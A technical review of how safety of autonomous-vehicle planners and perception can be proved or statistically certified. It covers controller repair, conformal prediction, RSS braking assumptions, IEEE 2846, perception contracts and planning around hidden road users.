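The group also tested a control barrier function learned by a neural network, and only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs remained safe. Training usually enforces the barrier inequality only at sampled states, so the learned function may violate it elsewhere. Engineers who replace a hand-derived barrier function with a learned one therefore need a new proof.

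Replacing the planner's path with a stored one could make the robot behave differently, so the paper also calculates how large the library must be. Suppose the planner has a probability p of producing a path close enough to the one it has just proposed. A library built from C attempts then contains such a path with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC). This assumes that all paths this similar can be verified and that there are no disturbances. If p is 5%, 60 attempts give a probability of at least 95%, but an unusual path has a smaller p and may need a much larger library.

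The method resembles the library of verified manoeuvres that Rizaldi and colleagues used for a rule-based planner. It is too slow to verify a new path while a car is driving, because bounding ten seconds of the wheeled robot's motion took 101 seconds. Checking stored results against a new arrangement of obstacles took only 0.12 seconds. But a road has people and vehicles that move during the manoeuvre, and Nath and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

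### Repairing a controller until it verifies

If verification fails, forbidding the last action before the unsafe state may come too late, because an earlier mistake may already have made a collision unavoidable. Retraining the network can correct the earlier mistake but may introduce new ones elsewhere.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to decide what to change in the controller. Their method, ReachECO, works on learned controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell. A verifier can look up that action, so it doesn't have to compute bounds on neuron outputs.

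ReachECO computes the reachable states one step at a time. When a state could become unsafe, it looks for a different action that allows the controller to stay safe. If it finds none, it goes back a step and looks for an action that leads to safety over a longer period. It also records states from which it has proved a violation is unavoidable. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. The result is either a verified controller or "unknown".

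Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair five adaptive cruise controllers, which keep a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Within the range of distances considered, the starting states covered about 96% of those from which the approaching car could still avoid a collision. ReachECO proved all five repaired controllers safe from these starting states for an unlimited time, because the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing and so formed an invariant. Given only a definition of collision and full braking as the repair, it took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the controller's decisions. The controllers' average score on their original training objective rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repairs did not make them overcautious by that measure. A competing method retrained the controllers for another 200,000 steps, but none became completely safe even in tests.

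However, the guarantee is much narrower than RSS's, because the model assumes that the vehicle ahead drives at a constant speed. A cruise controller that ReachECO has verified could still hit the car ahead if that car brakes.

In another experiment, a controller for a simulated car produced no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but the verifier could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the runs had missed a rare failure or the over-approximation had caused a false alarm, but the repair was small enough that the answer matters little. The number of cells and possible continuations grows quickly with more variables, and the paper describes scaling to such systems as the main challenge.

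### Certificates that come with a probability

When a network is too large for engineers to bound its outputs, they can sample its behaviour and prove a statistical statement about cases they haven't sampled. These methods don't require analysing the network's internals, so its size matters much less.

Scenario optimisation is one of them. Suppose engineers want to know how far a vehicle might stray from its planned path. They simulate N randomly chosen situations and record the largest deviation. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a theorem that says how many situations are enough:

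N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

Here d, the number of quantities the engineers estimate from the sample, is one. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the probability that a new situation exceeds the recorded maximum is then at most ε. With β set to 0.1%, they need 1,582 simulations for a risk ε of 1% and about 16 million for a risk of one in a million.

The confidence accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, while ε limits how often new situations may break the bound even if the sample was good. Both depend on how the engineers choose the situations. Smith and colleagues applied the method to a learned policy for racing drones and drew the starting states evenly from a region, so a risk of 1% refers to 1% of starts drawn that way. If real races often began in the dangerous 1%, crashes could be common even though the certificate was correct.

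Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for predictions. Engineers take n past predictions, for example of where pedestrians would be in two seconds, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They choose the error at position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)·(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If q is the error at that position, then

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 past predictions and α at 5%, q is the 95th smallest error. The proof requires only that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. If q is 1.2 metres, the planner can avoid a circle of that radius around each predicted position.

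This 95% is an average over all situations. If 90% of the predictions come from motorways and 10% from junctions, the method could cover 99% of the motorway cases and only 60% of the junction cases and still meet its target. The 95% also applies to each prediction separately, so if a car makes five predictions a second, one could fall outside its circle every four seconds on average. Most of these misses wouldn't cause a crash, but a planner that relies on the circles needs a far smaller α. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 past predictions.

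The formula requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. If engineers collect their data in quiet suburbs and the car then drives in a city centre, the new errors may be systematically larger. The probability of staying within q can then fall to any level, and engineers could not detect this from the original calculation. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) point out in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that real driving data often violate the standard assumption of independent samples from one fixed distribution.

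A planner can cause this problem itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) describes how using conformal prediction changes the way a car drives, and other road users respond to the change. If the car leaves larger gaps, for instance, more drivers might cut in. The past errors, however, came from traffic around a car that drove the old way. Binny's method repeatedly updates the controller and the predictions, and the paper gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two or three road users, the method improved the success rate by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

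*When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with differences in the traffic itself. It models the new conditions with a diffusion model, then enlarges the prediction regions to allow for a mismatch between this model and the real traffic. The regions achieved the guaranteed coverage under various changes in a simulator. On the road, the guarantee would hold only if the mismatch were no larger than the method allows for, and there is little data to check this in an unfamiliar environment.

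### End-to-end driving models

Recent surveys agree that large end-to-end models have no comparable proofs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) covers literature up to June 2026. It finds that most public papers report better test results rather than formal guarantees, and it describes formal verification of these models as much less developed than benchmarking. It excludes proprietary systems without enough published detail, so companies may have done unpublished work. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta et al., 2026) also lists limited safety guarantees among the weaknesses of planners that learn to act directly from observations. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of using vision-language models for driving and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

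It is hard to give a single size limit for verification, because the limit depends on what the proof has to cover:

| Verified system | Size | What can vary | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering networks (Ghalan and colleagues) | 5,152 to 101,888 neurons | one number per image | one |
| Controller for a wheeled robot (Nath and colleagues) | 16 hidden neurons | starting state and disturbances | 100 |
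| Cruise controllers (Kresse and colleagues) | cells over two state variables | distance and relative speed | unlimited |

Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, takes camera images as input and plans 6.4 seconds ahead. A proof about its driving would therefore have to account for a very large network, a vast set of possible images and many successive decisions.

Models of this type could at least make it easier to state what a proof should check. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short explanation before each trajectory, for example that it is slowing down for a red light. Yu and colleagues studied whether this text could serve as a specification for the trajectory. They examined 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from simulated scenes. They selected these for variety, so the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary driving.

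A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images didn't support. One described a vehicle as directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the planned trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but Yu and colleagues found that automated monitors often raised false alarms. A consistency check also cannot catch a dangerous manoeuvre that the explanation describes correctly.

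## What must be true of the car, the road and other road users?

Proofs about learned and rule-based planners depend on the same physical limits: how hard the ego vehicle can brake, how soon it starts braking, and what other road users might do in the meantime. A proof assumes these limits, so someone has to choose a value for each. Koopman and colleagues, who corrected the RSS distance formula, also examined how much these values vary on real roads.

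### What a wrong number costs

In the RSS example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second and the rear car stays 83 metres behind. That gap is based on the assumption that the rear car responds within half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8.

Suppose the rear car can brake at only 3. After the response time it is travelling at 31.5 metres per second, and it has 124 metres left before it reaches the place where the front car has stopped. It arrives there at

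√(31.5² − 2·3·124) ≈ 15.8 m/s,

or about 57 km/h. It has lost a quarter of its braking and hits the other car at half its speed, because a braking car sheds most of its speed in the last part of the stop.

The table applies the same calculation to other wrong assumptions, one at a time.

| What actually happens | Impact speed with a gap of 83 m | Gap that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| The rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 57 km/h | 125 m |
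| The rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 54 km/h | 111 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 34 km/h | 94 m |
| The front car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8 | 44 km/h | 102 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 76 km/h | 139 m |

The theorem remains true in every row. It simply doesn't apply, because one of its assumptions is false.

### Grip, slopes and bends

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road, however good its brakes are. The maximum friction force is μ·N, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and N is the force pressing the car onto the road. On flat ground N equals the car's weight, so the maximum deceleration is μ·g, where g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² therefore requires a μ of at least about 0.41, and braking at 8 m/s² requires at least about 0.82.

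On a downhill slope with angle θ, the limit falls to

g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards. Take a wet road with a μ of 0.41, just enough for the assumed braking on the flat. On a 10% gradient the car can brake at only about 3 metres per second squared, which is the first row of the table. On ice with a μ of 0.1, the two terms cancel and the car cannot slow down at all.

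Bends also use up grip, as in the condition that Stahl and colleagues wrote for their race car. At 30 metres per second, a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared. If the tyres can provide 4 in total, about 3.6 remains for braking. A banked road also raises or lowers N, depending on which way it tilts. Koopman and colleagues remark that the stopping distance on a downhill corkscrew turn would make a good question for a college physics exam, but a car on the road may not have the values needed to calculate it.

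### The ego vehicle's own brakes

A developer can measure how well its car brakes, but the result may not hold for long. Brakes fade when they overheat and weaken when a puddle splashes them. Cold, worn or overinflated tyres grip less well, and anti-lock brakes and stability control can interfere with a hard stop. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could use its brakes occasionally to check that nothing has changed. Gentle braking would reveal a broken brake, but not how much grip the tyres would have in an emergency stop.

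In the RSS formula, braking also reaches full strength instantly. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) generalises the safe distance to any braking profile, including one in which the force builds gradually. If the rear car in the example took 0.4 seconds to build up to full braking, it would need about 6 metres more.

### How hard the car ahead can brake

Assuming too low a braking limit for the front car is as dangerous as assuming too high a limit for the ego vehicle. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles cannot brake harder than about 1 g, or 9.8 metres per second squared, but that some on public roads probably can. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some rubber has a friction coefficient (μ) above 1. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the default values in a software library of RSS checks, puts the braking of modern cars at up to 12 metres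 per second squared. The library nevertheless starts from 8, a rule of thumb from German driving schools.

A law could forbid drivers from braking harder than the limit. RSS already treats staying within the limit as a car's duty to the one behind it. But Koopman and colleagues point out that a strict limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes, and Intel questions whether anyone would tolerate it.

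A boulder that falls onto the road can stop the front car almost instantly, regardless of its brakes. Hasuo excludes such events with what he calls the "no comet" argument: if a comet hits the car ahead, the driver behind is not responsible for the collision that follows. This settles the question of blame, but to prevent the crash, a planner would have to keep 139 metres behind the front car.

### Response time

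The response time is the time from when the front car brakes to when the ego vehicle's brakes take hold. Published values for automated cars vary widely. Hasuo gives 0.3 seconds as an example, while Intel suggests 1 second for the ego vehicle and 2 seconds for other drivers, assuming they are all human.

A late response is most harmful when the car is accelerating, as RSS allows. In the table, the extra half-second leads to an impact at 54 km/h because the rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared throughout. If it kept a constant speed, it would hit the front car at 18 km/h.

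Intel found the same effect in city traffic. At 50 km/h and with a response time of 2 seconds, allowing for acceleration of 4 metres per second squared doubles the required gap from 40 metres to about 80. Drivers in Germany commonly keep 25 metres. Intel therefore suggests assuming that cars accelerate only up to the speed limit. It decided against allowing a smaller gap when the planner does not plan to accelerate, because the car might still gain speed, for example downhill, and because RSS, if it became law, would require the same gap regardless of the plan.

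### When the road changes during a stop

According to Koopman and colleagues, the hardest cases occur when conditions change while the car is already braking. The RSS proof uses a single value for the car's braking throughout the stop, and the car sets its gap before it has information about conditions on the rest of the road.

The car ahead gives little warning of an icy road. In the example, the rear car brakes over 124 metres, the first 68 of which the front car crossed before it began to brake. If 20 of those 68 metres are icy and limit braking to 1 metre per second squared, the front car still stops normally, but the rear car hits it at 39 km/h.

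Braking depends on the friction of the few centimetres of road under each tyre, so an average value isn't enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes hard on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

The rear car would need a gap of 455 metres instead of 83 to be safe on ice all the way. It cannot create that gap once it reaches the ice, so it has to slow down or drop back beforehand, for example before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. Koopman and colleagues calculate that two cars travelling at 25 metres per second need a gap of over half a kilometre if the rear car is on ice and the front car has good grip. They propose switching between sets of assumptions as conditions change, since other road users would hardly accept such gaps on a warm summer day.

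Sometimes even a very large gap does not prevent a collision. In another of their examples, the front car slides down an icy hill and part of the way up the other side of the valley. The ego vehicle follows, starting on dry road and reaching the ice halfway down. The front car then slides backwards, and the two collide at the bottom.

### How far people may swerve, step or run

Some limits, such as those on sideways movement, describe how people ought to behave, because planning for everything they can do would be impractical. Intel considers cars 2 metres wide in lanes 3 metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side. It suggests assuming that another driver drifts sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared for 2 seconds, then slows the drift at 0.8 metres per second squared. At these limits, the car moves half a metre sideways, exactly to the edge of its lane.

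Real cars can swerve much harder than the planner assumes. Pek and Althoff allowed their test car a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. At only 2, a driver swerving round a pothole would cross a half-metre gap in 0.7 seconds. But a planner that allowed for such swerves could hardly ever drive alongside another car.

Pedestrians pose the same problem. An overview of speed measurements from the engineering association IEEE (2022) gives averages of about 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crossings. One study recorded a jaywalker at 4.6 metres per second, and the highest speed listed for a runner is 12.4, close to a sprinting record. Over the 2.625 seconds of the earlier runtime-checker example, a pedestrian covers about 5 metres at 2 metres per second, 12 metres at 4.6 and 33 metres at 12.4. A checker that assumed the highest speed would have to brake for people standing in shop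 doorways and front gardens.

Hidden people are an even harder problem. A child may run out from behind any parked car, but Koopman and colleagues write that there would be constant gridlock if planners assumed every parked car hid one. Human drivers judge the risk from context, for example by slowing down when a ball rolls into the street.

### What caution costs in traffic

*ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating critical test scenarios, says RSS distances are conservative mainly because they include a response time and assume weak braking by the ego vehicle. In the 83-metre example, the response time accounts for 27 metres and the difference in braking for 56.

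The required gap limits how many cars a motorway lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long, travels at 30 metres per second and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane can carry about 1,230 cars an hour with a gap of 83 metres and 750 with a gap of 139 metres. With a gap of 45 metres, which is more than many drivers keep at this speed, it could carry 2,160.

In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch used recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a boulevard and 6,101 on a highway in the United States to measure how often the gap to the vehicle ahead was too short to be safe. They then treated each car as automated, keeping its recorded motion but assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of 2.

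| Share of gaps that were unsafe | Boulevard | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time of 2 s | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Reaction time of 2 s, just after another vehicle merged in front | 48.3% | 78.6% |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s, just after another vehicle merged in front | 10.6% | 14.1% |

The percentages leave out gaps more than five times the safe distance. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with current traffic.

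This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that all vehicles brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared. Two cars at the same speed then need a gap only as long as the distance the rear car covers during its reaction time, or 9 metres at 30 metres per second. With the RSS values, 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car, they would need 56 metres even if the rear car reacted instantly. Althoff and Lösch justify the assumption by arguing that grip varies little between makes of tyre on the same road in the same weather. That leaves out worn tyres, hot brakes and patches of ice. The recordings also cannot show how other drivers would respond to automated cars, or how many vehicles the road could carry.

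### Checking the model against recordings

Conformance testing checks whether recorded vehicle behaviour stays within the limits of the model. Engineers start the model from a recorded state, compute the set of states it allows a moment later, and check whether the real vehicle's next recorded state lies in that set. They repeat this for the whole recording. A single state outside the set proves the model wrong, and the engineers must then widen its limits.

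If the model assumes the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, but a test car reaches only 3.5 on a wet road, the engineers can lower the assumed minimum to 3.5. The proof still holds because it covers any value that meets its conditions. However, the required gap grows from 83 metres to 101, so the more realistic limit permits fewer manoeuvres.

The model monitor that Bohrer and colleagues tested makes a similar comparison during the drive, and the simulated car often departed from the model.

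Like any other test, conformance testing covers only recorded behaviour. Even if 300 randomly chosen stops all decelerated at 4 metres per second squared or more, one stop in a hundred could still fall short. If the test cars never drove on ice, the recordings contain no evidence about how they behave on it.

Widening the limits works less well for other people's behaviour. In the merging figures above, more than a tenth of drivers who changed lanes left too little room even for a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds. RSS assumes that drivers don't cut in like this. A model that allowed them to cut in at any distance would match the recordings, but it would leave the planner no provably safe way to drive in traffic. Engineers therefore keep the assumption even though they know people break it, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

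### What IEEE 2846 asks of developers

The standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a developer must consider. The overview from IEEE's working group, based on a late draft, goes through common driving situations and lists the limits for each. They include:

| Situation | Limits on the other road user |
|---|---|
| Following someone | strongest braking |
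| Driving next to someone | sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Being followed | strongest acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | speed, how fast they change direction, response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | braking, acceleration, how fast they change direction |

These entries are symbols without values. A developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, for example, but the overview doesn't give a figure. The assumed behaviour must be "reasonably foreseeable", which the overview defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. Braking at 12 metres per second squared is technically possible, and enough recordings would show how often it happens, but the definition doesn't specify how rare it must be before a planner may ignore it. The overview presents the standard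 as the only framework for acceptable risk, but without such a threshold it leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

The standard's methods for checking compliance test whether a developer has used the assumptions, not whether they are true. One example in the overview is a module that confirms that each planned trajectory accounts for the assumptions. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

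The working group has since published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, which includes ways to find and validate suitable values. It has also completed an amendment, 2846a-2025, to add scenarios and types of road user. IEEE lists the amendment as approved but not yet published.

### Who should choose the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values for RSS. In *Vision Zero*, they say that maps built from data collected by ordinary cars could show how people behave on each road and help regulators choose rules for it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the values as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" that can differ from place to place.

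As of January 2022, IEEE had found only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule lets automated vehicles assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the system above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. Where no rule exists, developers have to choose the values, which are adjustable settings in Intel's library.

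It makes sense for the developer to set the limits for the ego vehicle's own brakes and response time, because it knows the car best and can test it, and a regulator can ask for the evidence. But the limits that cars assume about each other have to be the same for everyone, which individual developers cannot ensure. Suppose one company's planner assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, while another company lets its cars brake at 10. The first company's car can still hit the second's at 34 km/h, even if both cars satisfy their own specifications.

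*Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, a project of Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, aims to derive values for these assumptions from recordings of everyday driving in the United States. Such recordings would help whoever sets the values, by showing how often drivers brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. Deciding whether that is rare enough to ignore means trading crash risk against road space. Because that decision affects people who never bought an automated car, there is good reason to leave it to regulators.

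## What happens to the guarantee when the car misperceives the world?

Assumed limits on how other road users brake or swerve help only with those the car has accounted for. The sensing stage gives the planner a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and a proof about the planner assumes this list is correct within stated error bounds.

The list can be wrong in several ways. A measurement's error can exceed its bound. An object can be missing or have the wrong type. A road user can be hidden behind a bus or a hill, where no sensor on the car could detect it.

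### Errors with a known limit

A proof can cover measurement error, with no other changes, by requiring the plan to be safe for every value the measurement allows, including the worst. In the RSS example where two cars travel at 30 metres per second, the rear car needs a gap of 83 metres. If its sensors measure the front car's speed to within 1 metre per second and the distance to within 1 metre, the front car may be travelling at only 29 metres per second, in which case it stops in 3.7 metres less, and it may be a metre closer than measured. The rear car therefore needs a measured gap of 88 metres. A runtime checker handles error the same way when it starts each occupancy set from every position the measurement allows.

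The guarantee no longer holds once an error exceeds its bound. If the front car is really travelling at 25 metres per second, a true gap of 88 metres is about 12 metres too short, and the rear car can hit it at 36 km/h. A wider bound makes such cases rarer but requires a larger gap all the time.

### Objects missing from the list

Widening the measurements does not account for a missed object, because the checker computes one occupancy set for each entry in the list and a missed object has no entry.

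In principle, the planner could treat "nothing detected" as a measurement too, and allow for every situation that might have produced it, but then it could hardly move. If the detector sometimes misses a car 10 metres ahead, the planner would have to allow for a car 10 metres ahead on every road that looks empty.

A misclassified object is easier to handle than a missed one, because the checker still has its position. If a network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, the checker will treat the pedestrian as stationary. It could avoid this mistake by assuming that every object can move like the most agile type, but then the car would also have to brake for lamp posts.

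### Perception contracts

Even for an object the car detects, someone has to supply the error bound. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the problem to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit never speeds. But a neural network has no such known bound, and its errors depend on light and weather in ways nobody can write down.

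Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois therefore work out how much error the controller can tolerate, then measure how often the network stays within it. They call the link between the two a perception contract. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of perceived values, and it must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance.** In every environment considered, the value that the network reports in state x lies in M(x).
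- **Correctness.** The controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever value in M(x) it receives.

If both correctness and conformance hold, the vehicle is safe. Engineers can prove correctness with the methods they use for any controller, because the proof no longer involves the network. They have to rely on samples to check conformance, because it still depends on the network.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, applied the idea to a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using a camera. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. The invariant is that the tracking error, which combines distance and angle, never grows from one step to the next. The team divided the possible states into as many as 160 cells. For each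 cell, they used a solver to search for the smallest misperception that would make the tracking error grow, and the contract allows anything smaller. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, then confirmed that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every value the contract allows.

Hsieh and colleagues tested conformance on simulated images of straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division into cells, over 90% of LaneNet's outputs were within the contract in several cells, but the share was low near the centre of the lane. A car that is perfectly centred has no tracking error, so any misperception makes it steer away and breaks the invariant. They consider this less of a problem because the car is where it should be, but the proof still doesn't cover the real network in those cells. An invariant that let the car wander slightly around the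 centre might tolerate more error, but someone would have to find it and prove it.

They also warn that the percentages are not the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions and angles evenly.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues later generated contracts automatically for an electric car's lane tracking and for a robot that follows crop rows (*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, 2023). They report that the contracts also held up well on images collected while the systems were running.

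### What is proved and what is sampled

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest numbers, although its main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. The method fits a contract to the network's measured errors. If errors within the contract could take the aircraft out of a safe corridor, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors and tries again.

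To estimate conformance to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, they need

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

samples. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 34,500, which they rounded up to 40,000. The algorithm succeeded after 12 rounds.

| Claim | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If perception always conforms, the aircraft stays in the corridor | proof | holds for every starting position and lighting condition in the certified set |
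| Perception conforms in at least 90% of cases | sampling | 92.4% of samples conformed |
| The aircraft lands safely in certified conditions | simulation | 30 of 30 landings safe |
| The aircraft may not land safely in other conditions | simulation | 8 of 10 landings unsafe |

The proof requires perception to conform every time, but the sampling targets only 90% conformance, so together they don't prove that the aircraft lands safely. In one of the 30 safe landings, the aircraft left the reachable set computed in the proof but stayed in the corridor.

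The sampling result has the same limits as the statistical certificates for learned planners. It holds only for the mix of positions and lighting in the samples, and confirming a failure rate of one in a million would take millions of samples. A single misread image rarely causes a crash, but fog or glare tends to cause many in a row.

The method also helps find the limits of an ODD. It excluded conditions in which overall brightness was nearly normal but sun glare hid the runway markings from the network. Testing only for darkness would have missed these conditions. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from showing that a system stays within safe limits to showing that it settles back onto its intended path, again by identifying the conditions in which this holds.

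### Correcting perception during the drive

A perception contract gives the values that the network might report in a known state. During a drive, the car has the report and needs the state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) inverts the contract, so that it takes a report and gives a set that contains the true value with high probability.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) correct a cruise controller with software that infers a set of possible states from each perception report and passes the riskiest one to the controller. For instance, if a reported distance of 30 metres could mean anything from 20 to 34, the controller acts as if the vehicle ahead were 20 metres away. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state. To produce the sets, they trained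 a neural network on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving.

Experiments in the CARLA simulator covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. Five of the six weather conditions were extreme, with fog and rain.

| Source of the car's information | Safe in fog and rain | Safe under clear skies |
|---|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 45 of 45 | 9 of 9 |
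| Neural networks | 0 of 45 | 9 of 9 |
| Neural networks with correction | 33 of 45 | 9 of 9 |

The controllers and roads were the same in every row, so perception alone accounts for the difference. With the correction, the 33 recovered scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set, so the theorem did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

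One published screenshot shows a vehicle that the network failed to detect in bad weather, so the software has no reported distance to correct.

### Two sensors and a multiplication

A safety proof doesn't cover objects the car fails to detect, so developers try to make such misses extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. A company would have to drive for about 10⁹ hours, or 30 billion miles, to demonstrate this on the road, and start again whenever it changed the planner. They argue that about 10⁵ hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing stage, provided that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object.

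The saving comes from multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose each subsystem has a probability p of missing an important object in an hour of driving, and the car is in danger only if both miss it. If the misses are independent,

P(both miss) = p²

To get 10⁻⁹, p has to be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 32,000 hours. A subsystem with exactly that rate would miss about three objects in 10⁵ hours and would have only a 4% chance of missing none. A 10⁵-hour recording without any misses is therefore good evidence that the subsystem is reliable enough. Developers can also replay the recording whenever they change the sensing software, but they can't test a planner this way because other drivers react to what the car does.

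If the misses are not independent, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p·q

where q is the probability that one subsystem misses an object when the other has missed it. Independence means that q equals p, or about 0.003%. In practice, heavy spray can blind two sensors at once, and both subsystems may fail on a kind of object that nobody anticipated. If q is 1%, both miss an object about once in 3 million hours. That is over 300 times the target and only three times better than the figure for human drivers.

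This can happen even if the sensors don't affect each other. Suppose dense fog accounts for 1% of driving time and causes all the misses. Each subsystem then misses an object about once in 316 hours of fog. Even if the misses are independent within the fog, the subsystems fail together once in 10⁵ hours of fog, or once in 10⁷ hours of driving, which is 100 times the target rate.

A recording of 10⁵ hours can confirm how often each subsystem fails, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they fail together. With q at 1%, the recording would have only a 3% chance of containing a joint miss. Measuring the joint rate directly would take billions of hours again, so the claim of independence needs other evidence, such as an analysis of what could disable both subsystems.

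Redundancy also causes more unnecessary braking if either subsystem can add an object to the list, because the car then responds to false alarms from both.

### Road users out of sight

Even flawless sensors would not detect a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions of this kind involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 2024. A city bus had hidden a car, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist, and an SUV had hidden a car turning left. The collision reports contain no finding of fault.

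A proof can handle hidden road users better than ones the sensors fail to detect in plain view, because the car can calculate which areas its sensors don't reach. The checker places a phantom road user at the edge of the visible area and assumes it could have any speed and direction that the traffic rules allow there. It then computes an occupancy set for the phantom, as it would for a detected vehicle. Real vehicles further back could only get in the way later, so the phantom covers them too.

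Earlier observations make these sets smaller. If a side street was empty one second before a bus blocked the view, and the speed limit there is 14 metres per second, a hidden car can have moved at most 14 metres into the empty stretch.

Nyberg and colleagues built a planner that accounts for phantoms from the start. Every 0.2 seconds, it constructs a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds. It keeps only branches that avoid collisions if visible vehicles behave as predicted and no hidden road users appear. The car must also be able to stop safely from the end of each segment, whatever other road users do, including hidden ones. The planner then chooses the smoothest branch that stays close to the desired speed. If no branch meets both conditions, the car carries out the stop it verified in the previous cycle, much like a fail-safe trajectory.

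The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The car detects and tracks everything in its line of sight perfectly.
- Hidden road users obey the traffic rules.
- The computed sets contain everything that rule-abiding road users could do.
- The car starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

In the simulation, the car drove along a single lane over the crest of a hill, which reduced its view from 50 metres to 15. At its desired speed of 15 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. With a view of 15 metres, it can safely travel at only about 11 metres per second.

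| Planner | Stationary vehicle behind the crest | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | cannot stop in time | stays close to the desired speed |
| The same planner with a checker | emergency braking, stops just in time | the same emergency braking, then rapid acceleration until the checker intervenes again |
| Plans for phantoms | slows down early and stops in time | slows down early, with no intervention |

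The new planner is no safer than the old one with a checker, since both stop in time, but it avoids braking hard at every crest. Nyberg and colleagues tested it only on this one road, with all traffic moving in the same direction. A hidden oncoming vehicle would require a lower speed. Adding a phantom child behind every parked car would cause the gridlock that Koopman and colleagues describe.

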